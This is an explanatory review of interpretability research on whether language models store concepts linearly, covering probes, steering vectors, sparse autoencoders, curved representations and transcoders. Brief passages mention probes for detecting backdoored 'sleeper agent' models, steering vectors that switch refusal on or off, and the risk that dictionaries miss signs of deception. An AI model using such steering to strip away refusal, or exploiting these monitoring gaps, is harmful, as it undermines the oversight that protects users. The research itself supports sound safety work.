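Researchers have found directions for many features of ordinary language. Lee and colleagues list a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, and directions for latitude, longitude and the release dates of books in Pythia and LLaMA-2. Researchers have both read several features with a linear probe and changed the model's output by adding a vector for the same feature. These features include sentiment, liberal or conservative political perspective, and a group of traits such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. In Anthropic's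 Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model write about the bridge.

Each such result supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that networks store some features as directions. But a list of successes can't show what share of features are linear, because researchers mostly search with methods that can find only linear ones. Lee and colleagues report that White and colleagues (2021) recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear probes, in several languages. Park and colleagues, whose study supports linearity, found directions in LLaMA-2 for gender, translation and plurals, but not for the relation between a part and its whole.

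Statistical tests provide only limited evidence for linear representation. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings line up better with attributes such as age and occupation than with randomly shuffled attributes. Lee and colleagues point out that such a test can reject only the specific random model it uses. Embeddings can be more linear than expected by chance and still hold much of their information nonlinearly.

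### Why training might favour linear structure

The last layer of a language model has some linear structure by construction. In Park and colleagues' notation, the model's score for a next token y is λ(x) · γ(y), the product of the text's last-layer activation and the token's stored vector. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)].

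The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. A linear probe can therefore read the model's log-odds between any two next tokens exactly, whatever happens in the earlier layers.

Training can add more structure. Suppose that whatever in a text makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" also makes "woman" more likely relative to "man", by the same factor. The two log-odds then differ by the same amount for every text, which means that

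λ(x) · {[γ(queen) − γ(king)] − [γ(woman) − γ(man)]}

is the same number for every x. If the activations vary in all directions, this is possible only if the vector in curly brackets is zero. The step from "king" to "queen" must then equal the step from "man" to "woman", which is the pattern behind word arithmetic.

Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove more general results about matching log-odds. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing that gradient descent also has a bias that encourages linearity when the log-odds don't match.

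These proofs, like Park and colleagues', apply only to the last layer, but experimental results are usually clearest in the middle of the network. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering vectors for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. In a 28-layer model, they worked best at layer 15 for a set of six traits, including refusal and truthfulness.

Lee and colleagues regard this mismatch as an open problem, but it may be less clear-cut than they suggest. They count the Othello network among the middle-layer cases, but its probe accuracy rises from 99% in the middle layers to 99.6% near the end. They also say that non-linear representations occur most often in the last layer, but one of their examples is a study of numbers whose researchers fitted a non-linear shape from the first layer onwards.

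### Common facts and rare ones

Merullo and colleagues looked for a factor that predicts when linear structure appears. They studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet. As a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers produce an activation s at the musician's name, and its last layer produces an activation o from which it predicts "trumpet". Many non-linear steps lie between the two, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates them all:

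o ≈ W · s + b.

The matrix W measures how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. Merullo and colleagues averaged W over eight examples of a relation, scaled the result, and tested whether the same formula worked for other subjects. If it does, one can use it to calculate a change to the activation for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar". Their main measure, which they call causality, is the share of such edits that succeed.

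They applied this to about two dozen relations in three models: OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they also searched about two trillion tokens of training text to count how often each subject and object appeared together. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with this count. It correlated less strongly with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared at all.

Causality averaged above 90% for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether the count passed the threshold early or late in training.

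The relation between stars and their constellations was one of the rare ones, with pairs appearing together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but only 44% of the edits worked. The model must have some way of recalling these facts that one linear formula doesn't capture well. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether a different formula for each star would capture it or the process is strongly non-linear.

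A statistical model predicted how often a relation's objects occurred in the training data from measurements of how linear the relation was. For relations it had not seen before, about 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true frequency. However, Merullo and colleagues didn't train models on data in which they had changed the frequency of particular facts. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, so the evidence doesn't prove that frequency causes linearity.

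If the pattern extends beyond facts, linear methods will work better for common features than for rare ones. This would make them less useful for finding behaviour that is too rare for tests to reveal.

### Days on a circle and numbers on a helix

Some features have a shape that a single direction can't represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months around another. GPT-2 also represents the years of the 20th century in a circle.

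A two-dimensional shape could be a single two-dimensional feature or two simpler features seen together. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if it can be rotated and shifted so that it splits into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They suggest that the latitude and longitude of places might be independent, and that features for different dog breeds might never be active together. A circle meets neither condition, because its horizontal and vertical positions are usually both non-zero and each restricts the other. For example, a point at the far right of the circle has to be at middle height.

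To see whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 did little better than guessing on either task, although it also has the circles.

For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues then replaced the point for one day with the point for another. They also set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all the prompts, so that it couldn't reveal the original day. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. When they tried points away from the circle in one of Mistral's layers, the answer depended on the point's angle, as one would expect if the angle represents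 the day.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more complicated shape for the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe it as a helix, a curve that goes around while moving forward. The forward part is a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. The rest is four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 37 sits at the same point as 7, 17 and 27, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit.

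They tested the helix on addition by running a model on one sum and inserting the activation for a number from another. They measured how far this raised the score of the other sum's answer in GPT-J, and compared the full activation with simplified versions of it:

| What they inserted | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| The full activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
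| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial curve with as many terms as the helix | 3.09 |

The helix keeps most of the information that the model needs for addition, and the circles provide most of the effect. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, it had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from the formula's flexibility.

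Their account of how the models add is less complete. They describe a process similar to turning the hands of a clock, in which attention brings the helices for both numbers to the last token, later layers build the helix for the sum, and the final layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that builds the sum's helix. For three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix also preserved less of the useful information than the nine directions of greatest variation did, so the models' representation of numbers probably has further structure that the helix leaves out.

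### Positions stored by size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious counterexample. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all its information about earlier tokens in a single list of numbers, called its state. Csordás and colleagues trained one type of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in their state, repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

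These small networks gave each symbol roughly the same direction wherever it appeared, and used the size of the vector to mark its position. This is like storing the digits 7, 3 and 5 as the single number 0.735. The first digit has the largest effect, and one has to subtract 0.7 before reading the second. No single threshold can detect a 3 in second place, because numbers with a 3 there lie in separate intervals, such as 0.03 to 0.04 and 0.13 to 0.14. Similarly, the networks produce the first token, remove its contribution from their state, and can then produce the next. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

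They tested this by trying to change one or more tokens in the stored sequence. If each position had its own flat subspace, replacing the contents of that subspace should change the token there and leave the others alone. The first two rows of the table show how often this worked, for single tokens and for neighbouring pairs. The last row shows how often it worked to swap one symbol's vector for another's at the size that matched the position:

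| Method | 48 numbers | 64 numbers | 256 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each token | 0% | 0% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| A size for each position | 83% | 87% | 91% | 94% |

The subspace methods might have failed on the small networks because the search for subspaces was poor. Csordás and colleagues checked this by training similar small networks that didn't receive their own earlier outputs while repeating the sequence, and the search succeeded on those.

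Lack of space is a plausible reason for the onion. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 dimensions of the state, and the onion needs directions only for the 30 symbols. The larger networks have more room and use separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models also have to fit a huge number of features into a relatively small activation, so something similar could appear in them, but they didn't test this in transformers. The onion also suits reading a list in order, and wouldn't let a network look up whichever item it needs.

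### Curved manifolds

A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly bent through many dimensions. If a feature changes gradually, as the time of day or the size of a number does, its activation may move along a curve, such as a circle or a helix. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" falls on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" falls on the Tuesday side, so the points on the circle between the seven days are also meaningful.

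Lee and colleagues cite studies from 2025 on curved representations as counterexamples to linearity. Lei and Cooper found that LLaMA-3 70B arranges the periodic table of the elements in a spiral, and Modell and colleagues further studied the circles for days and months. Lee and colleagues report no interventions on the spiral, so it is weaker evidence about how a model works than the circles of Engels and colleagues or the number helix.

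### Is a circle still linear?

A common reply to these results is that a circle lies in a flat plane, so a feature shaped like one is still linear. According to Csordás and colleagues, Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", argued in 2024 that the linear representation hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are directions and that each feature has only one dimension, and he considered the first more important. Engels and colleagues largely accept this distinction. They call their circles linear in that the circles lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, but non-linear in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

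The reply is informative only if the subspace has few dimensions relative to the number of points. Any seven points lie in a flat subspace of at most seven dimensions, so finding such a subspace for the days of the week would show nothing about them. But the days fit in a plane, which is a real finding. The number helix is also a real finding, because its nine terms fit 100 numbers into at most nine dimensions.

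Under this reply, some uses of linearity still work for a circle, but others don't. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). Projecting each day onto Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days. A linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 can therefore detect Monday perfectly, and similar probes can detect the other six.

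Steering is harder because the vector needed to move one day forward depends on the starting day. Moving from Monday to Tuesday means adding (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Thursday to Friday means adding (0, −0.87), which points almost the opposite way. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday turns the point slightly back towards Wednesday. No single vector moves every day to the next, so the subspace and intervention versions fail for the concept "one day later".

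A rotation by a seventh of a turn does move every day to the next. One can write a rotation as a matrix, so "the day after" would still count as a linear relation in the sense that Merullo and colleagues use for facts. The mathematics stops being linear when the size of the rotation depends on another feature, as in "Two days from Monday". The formula for adding angles,

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b,

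multiplies quantities that belong to different features. But this concerns how the model combines features, and Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis is only about how it stores them.

The reply doesn't work for the small recurrent networks, because their positions all share the same space. Changing a separate subspace for each position almost never worked. The whole state does lie in a flat space of 64 dimensions, but so would any 64 numbers. In the simplified picture, the state is still a sum of vectors, so it fits Elhage and colleagues' formula, but it breaks their requirement that each feature have its own direction, because "7 in first place" and "7 in second place" share one. In Garg and colleagues' terms, linear representation can hold here while linear accessibility fails.

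The reply also doesn't apply to rare facts. Merullo and colleagues found that one linear formula works poorly for constellations, which leaves the actual form of the representation unknown. They didn't find a curved shape that might turn out to lie in a plane.

### Which version each result affects

Whether the strong version of the hypothesis survives depends on whether it requires every feature to have a single direction or only a small flat subspace:

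| Feature | Did an intervention confirm that the model uses it? | One direction | A small flat subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mine" and "yours" in Othello | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentiment and political perspective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Days and months | Yes, in Mistral and Llama | No | Yes |
| Numbers in addition | Yes, in three models | No | Yes |
| Elements in the periodic table | None reported | No | Unclear |
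| Tokens by position, small GRUs | Yes | No | No |
| Tokens by position, large GRUs | Yes | Not tested | Yes |

The way transformers represent days, months and numbers refutes the strong version if it requires one direction per feature. If it allows small flat subspaces, only the results on small recurrent networks clearly refute it, and nobody has shown that large language models store anything the way those networks do. The results on facts concern a linear formula relating two activations, so they don't belong in the table. They support the separate claim that simple linear relations between concepts are common for frequent facts and less reliable for rare ones.

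The Othello board alone establishes the weak version. The many other successes make a linear probe a reasonable first thing to try on an unexamined feature.

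## Where probes, steering and sparse autoencoders rely on linearity

Linear methods return a direction or a list of concepts even when a feature isn't represented linearly, and the output may give no sign of the problem. The resulting error depends on the method, because probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders each use linearity differently.

### Linear probes

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activations from one place in a model and labels each one according to whether the feature is present. The usual probe for a yes-or-no feature is logistic regression:

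p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b)).

Here h is the activation and p is the estimated probability that the feature is present. Training adjusts the probe vector w and the constant b to maximize the probability of the labels.

The probe is linear because it computes w · h + b. The activations for which this equals zero form a flat boundary, and the probe classifies activations on one side as "yes" and on the other as "no". If no flat boundary separates the two groups, the probe makes mistakes even when the activations contain all the information needed to tell the groups apart.

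Suppose a model stores the days of the week only as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and a council collects bins on Mondays and Thursdays. A straight line can separate neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but not Monday and Thursday, because other days lie between them on both sides. The best linear probe for bin days gets six of the seven days right, compared with five for always answering "no". A small neural network could get all seven right from the same activations.

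Probes can also look better than they are. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit any set of labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples in general position, so researchers have to test it on examples it wasn't trained on. A non-linear probe is more flexible still, so it may compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the activation. As Lee and colleagues note, Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe for grammatical structure in 2019 because they wanted one too simple to learn grammar by itself, and they didn't claim that the model's representations were linear.

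Probes take little compute and have proved useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists uses that include removing knowledge from models and detecting "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave on a cue.

### Steering vectors

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to take a difference of means. A researcher collects activations from two sets of prompts, say A, which the model refuses, and B, which it answers, and subtracts one average from the other:

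v = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B).

The researcher can then add a multiple of v to an activation, or project out its direction to remove the concept. With v̂ as v rescaled to length one, the two operations are

h′ = h + αv and h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂.

Suppose activations really are sums of representation vectors, h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Then

v = Δ₁W₁ + Δ₂W₂ + …,

where Δ₁ is the difference between the two sets in the average strength of feature 1, and so on. The vector isolates refusal only if every other feature has the same average strength in both sets. If the refused prompts also contain more chemistry, v will include some chemistry.

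When a concept isn't linear, the difference of means can miss it completely. For example, if set B contains each of the seven days on the circle once and set A contains the day after each of them, every point moves a large distance, 0.87. But both sets contain the same seven days, so their averages are equal and v is zero. A researcher would find no direction for "one day later".

Projection has the opposite problem of seeming to remove a concept that is still there. If a researcher projects out the circle's horizontal direction, each day keeps its height: 0 for Monday, 0.78 for Tuesday, 0.97 for Wednesday, 0.43 for Thursday, −0.43 for Friday, −0.97 for Saturday and −0.78 for Sunday. All seven heights are different, so later layers could still distinguish the days.

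Even for a linear concept, projection can remove too much. In the earlier toy layer with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), a text with two units of cat and one of happy had the activation (2.6, 0.8). Projecting out the cat direction leaves (0, 0.8), and the correct probe for "cat" now gives −0.6 instead of 0, because the projection also removed the part of "happy" that lay along the cat direction.

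Steering nevertheless works well for some important behaviours. Arditi and colleagues (2024) calculated a difference-of-means vector for refusal, and could change whether models refused requests by adding it or projecting it out. They took this as evidence that a single direction controls refusal. Yao and colleagues object that the two interventions support different claims, since the vector's length matters for addition but not for projection. They also point out that researchers measure length differently. Contrastive Activation Addition rescales its vectors to make different behaviours comparable, but the earlier Activation Addition method doesn't, so a multiplier of 2 can mean a much larger change in one study than in another.

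### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-of-means vectors find only concepts for which someone has collected labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It trains on millions of activations from one place in a model and learns to rebuild each one from a few entries in a large dictionary.

It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list f of latent strengths, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation ĥ:

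f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values, and often small positive ones, to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which grows as the autoencoder uses more latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. On average, only 35 to 44 latents were active at a time.

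Early sparse autoencoders used the sum of the strengths as the penalty, which makes the strengths too low. If a concept has strength s and its latent has exactly the right direction, training minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2. Newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest strengths (TopK) or by learning a threshold for each latent and penalising the number of active latents instead of their strengths (JumpReLU).

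To find out what a latent means, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe those texts. Many latents are easy to describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to the small model Pythia-70M and, according to Lee and colleagues, found features such as words beginning with "w". Larger dictionaries have since produced latents for individual chemical elements and the Golden Gate Bridge. Kantamneni and colleagues list some practical successes by other researchers, who have used sparse autoencoders to remove bias from classifiers, to find undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when they had few labelled examples.

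A sparse autoencoder's decoder can only add up fixed directions, so the method assumes that concepts are directions. Measuring reconstruction error adds an assumption about which differences between activations matter. Yao and colleagues show that a change of coordinates can leave every latent strength the same if the autoencoder is adjusted to match, but that the error generally stays the same only if the change preserves lengths. The earlier change of coordinates, which doubled the first entry of every activation, would make errors in that entry count four times as much. Training a new autoencoder on the changed activations could then produce a different dictionary, even though the model behaves identically.

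### One circle, 32 latents

Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle of radius one, and the autoencoder may use only one latent to reconstruct each point. That latent can produce only points on its own ray. Assume the rays start at the centre of the circle, so the decoder's constant is zero in this plane.

If the angle between a point and the ray is θ, the nearest position on the ray is cos θ from the centre. The squared error is

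1 − cos²θ = sin²θ.

The point's own squared length is 1, so keeping the error below 1% requires sin θ < 0.1, which means θ < 5.74°. Each latent therefore covers at most 11.48° of the circle. Since 360 / 11.48 is about 31.4, the autoencoder needs 32 latents:

| Largest squared error allowed | Latents needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 315 |

With 32 latents, each would respond to a period of 45 minutes. Someone reading the dictionary would see 32 concepts, such as "around half past seven in the morning", although the model has one two-dimensional concept.

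If two latents could be active at once, three would be enough for a perfect reconstruction. They could point towards midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., and every time of day would be a sum of positive multiples of the nearest two. But reconstructing 4 a.m. would then take a strength of 1 from both the midnight and 8 a.m. latents, a total of 2, whereas a single latent pointing close to 4 a.m. would take only about 1. Whether training settles on three latents, 32 or something in between therefore depends on the sparsity penalty and the size of the dictionary, not on how the model uses the time of day.

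A researcher can still recover the circle by looking at the right latents together. Leask and colleagues cite a group of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions of the names of the days form a cycle. But the researcher has to work out which latents belong together, and a list of descriptions of individual latents doesn't show this.

### Splitting and absorption

The circle is an extreme case of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a large dictionary replace a broad one in a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues describe a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that splits into three latents, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting isn't necessarily harmful, because a researcher can recombine the latents and may sometimes prefer the finer ones.

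Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that a sparse autoencoder latent may seem to represent a general concept but fail to activate on some examples of it, because a narrower latent activates instead. They call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty can be lower when one latent represents two features that occur together. Suppose that "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions of length one, and that the word "short" has both features with strength 1. With a separate latent for each feature, the strengths add up to 2. A single latent with a direction of length one, halfway between the two, can reproduce the activation exactly with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, as long as the "starts with S" latent stays off for "short".

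This works because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial activations made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature switched off whenever the specific one was present. Every feature in this experiment was a direction, so absorption can make an autoencoder learn the wrong dictionary even if the linear representation hypothesis is true.

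The same thing happens in language models. In one dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that responded to most words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a separate latent for that word instead. A linear probe still classified "short" correctly, and the model could name its first letter. The direction of the "short" latent had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the "starts with S" probe, but the "short" latent was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount.

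When Chanin and colleagues switched this latent off, the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the other letters, fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a latent that anyone would have labelled "the word *short*".

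They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and no latent identified first letters as well as a linear probe. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Allowing more latents to be active made the first-letter latents miss fewer words but respond to more of the wrong ones. Absorption is probably more common than they measured, because they counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent had by far the largest effect.

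First letters are a convenient test because anyone can check the right answer, but there would be no agreed set of correct labels for a concept such as deception. A latent might activate on hundreds of examples of deception but not on one particular kind, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would miss this.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If larger dictionaries only divided the same concepts more finely, researchers could choose whichever level of detail they wanted. Leask and colleagues tested whether there is one correct dictionary. They call the units in such a dictionary canonical, meaning that the list is unique and complete, and that none of its concepts can be broken down further.

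They compared dictionaries by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by the similarity between their directions.

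Small sparse autoencoder dictionaries leave out some features that larger ones capture. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller one with 768. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

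Large dictionaries have a different fault: they merge concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined latents, even if the rest of the model treats colour and shape separately.

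To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It rebuilt each direction from a set of 2,304 more basic ones, using four on average. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

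The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance in the originals, so the breakdown was far from complete. The experiments also covered just two fairly small models. Leask and colleagues conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reveal canonical units, though they don't claim that such units can't exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task.

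### What the dictionaries leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly. Researchers call the missing part dark matter, and it is important for safety because it could contain a warning sign. If the missing part consists of linear features that the dictionary was too small to include, larger dictionaries should eventually capture them. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looks for evidence of this in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

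They first used a single matrix B to predict the error h − ĥ from the activation h. They called the predictable part, Bh, linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear part accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The linear error shrank as dictionaries got larger, but in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes, as long as the number of active latents was about the same.

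If the trend continues, making dictionaries of this kind larger will never remove the nonlinear error. In other layers the error seemed to fall somewhat as dictionaries grew, but there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

The nonlinear error may contain fewer undiscovered concepts than the linear error. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each part separately, the one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Leaving out the nonlinear error still harmed the model's predictions about as much as one would expect from its size, so it was not just noise.

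None of this proves that the model stores concepts nonlinearly. The encoder sets small values to zero, which is a nonlinear step, so it can make nonlinear errors even when the features are linear. Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more accurate way of choosing latents for each activation. It reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

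One test supports linearity. Suppose an activation is a sum of perpendicular vectors of length one, each either present or absent. Its squared length is then the number of features present, which a linear probe can compute by adding up one measurement per feature. In real models, a linear probe predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly. It predicted the squared length of the nonlinear error noticeably less well, which suggests that most of each activation is a sum of linear features but the nonlinear error is not.

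### Random networks and simple probes

Since nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts, researchers often judge dictionaries by how easy their latents are to describe. In the usual automated test, a language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active on other texts. More accurate predictions give a higher interpretability score.

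In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random parameters. In many settings, the interpretability scores and reconstruction errors were similar to those for trained models. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a latent that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to describe regardless of what the network does with that word. High average scores therefore don't show that a sparse autoencoder has found concepts the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a random network, but they still consider the usual scores useful if researchers don't rely on them alone.

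A more demanding test of a dictionary is whether it helps with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if latents correspond to a model's real concepts, probes built from a few latents should learn faster and be less affected by misleading data than probes built from raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or happy tweets, and mainly used activations from Gemma 2 9B.

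Kantamneni and colleagues compared two imaginary researchers. The first could choose among five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and the second could also choose probes built from 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents. For each task, each researcher picked the method that did best on validation data, and its performance was then measured on separate test data. This keeps the second researcher from benefiting merely from more attempts at the test.

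With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made the average result slightly worse. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 1,024 down to 2, and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The second researcher chose latent-based probes on up to 40 tasks, but the average result did not meaningfully improve. In a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels wrong, latent-based probes were no better than logistic regression. Latents helped reveal mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods on raw activations gave similar results.

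Latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain information that it lacks. They could help a probe only by making the right pattern easier to learn, but they didn't help on these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues mention two other negative results. One study found latents worse than individual neurons at separating geographical facts, and another found them less effective than simpler methods for removing knowledge about biological weapons.

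These comparisons don't test whether sparse autoencoders can help find concepts that nobody has thought to look for, which is where they have the clearest advantage. Every probe in the study had labels, so someone had already chosen the concept. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can find a new concept in the dictionary, then collect examples and train a probe for it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

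### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point but doesn't explain how the model got from one activation to the next. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates a step in the computation. It receives the input h of a multi-layer perceptron, the block that transforms the activation at each position, and predicts the block's output:

ŷ = W_dec σ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec.

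Training a transcoder minimises ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖² plus a sparsity penalty, where h is the MLP's input and ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's output. According to Leask and colleagues, transcoders have made it easier to analyse how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another.

By putting transcoders in place of these blocks throughout a model, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how active latents influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. Each layer adds to the activation, so the influence of an earlier latent i on a later latent j is easy to calculate when the connection between them is direct. If latent i has strength fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j has encoder weights eⱼ, the influence is

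fᵢ × (eⱼ · dᵢ).

For example, suppose the prompt is "The river that runs through the capital of France is the". A "Paris" latent has strength 4 and eⱼ · dᵢ is 0.5, so it contributes 2.0 to a "Seine" latent. A "river" latent contributes another 1.2, and the constant is −1.5. The "Seine" latent's strength is then 1.7. Without "Paris", its total would be −0.3 and it would be off. A researcher can test this part of the graph by switching off "Paris" in the real model and checking whether "Seine" becomes a less likely output.

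Influence between latents at different positions in the text also passes through attention. Researchers hold the attention patterns and some rescaling steps fixed at their values on that prompt so that the contributions add up. The graph can therefore show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to those words. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears in the graph as unexplained error.

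Transcoders can also represent a calculation in a misleading form. Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" have 49 combinations of number and day if the number runs from one to seven. A transcoder could reproduce every answer perfectly by learning one latent for each combination, active only when that number and day appear together. The graph would then show a lookup table with 49 entries, although the model might compute the answer by rotating the point that represents the day around a circle by an amount that depends on the number.

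### Structure in the data or in the model

Some interpretability researchers argue that a method that uses only the activations in one layer can't identify the model's own variables, however good the dictionary is. Activations depend on the data as well as the model, so they can contain patterns from the data that the model never uses.

A small model could estimate the price of a house by adding a fixed amount per square metre and a fixed amount per room. Large houses in the data have more rooms, so the activations lie close to a curve. A sparse autoencoder might use dozens of latents to represent this curve. But the curve comes from how size and number of rooms are related in the data, and the model would do the same calculation for a huge house with one room.

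The way a network calculates something can also create patterns in its activations that the network doesn't use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the square of a number, and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum corresponds to a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations. The activations also vary along other directions, and they don't show which one the next layer uses, so a researcher has to look at that layer's weights to find it.

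Activations alone also cannot show whether a model treats "blue square" as one concept or two. Even the dictionary that describes the activations most simply may be the wrong one, because a model can use its concepts in a form that isn't the sparsest.

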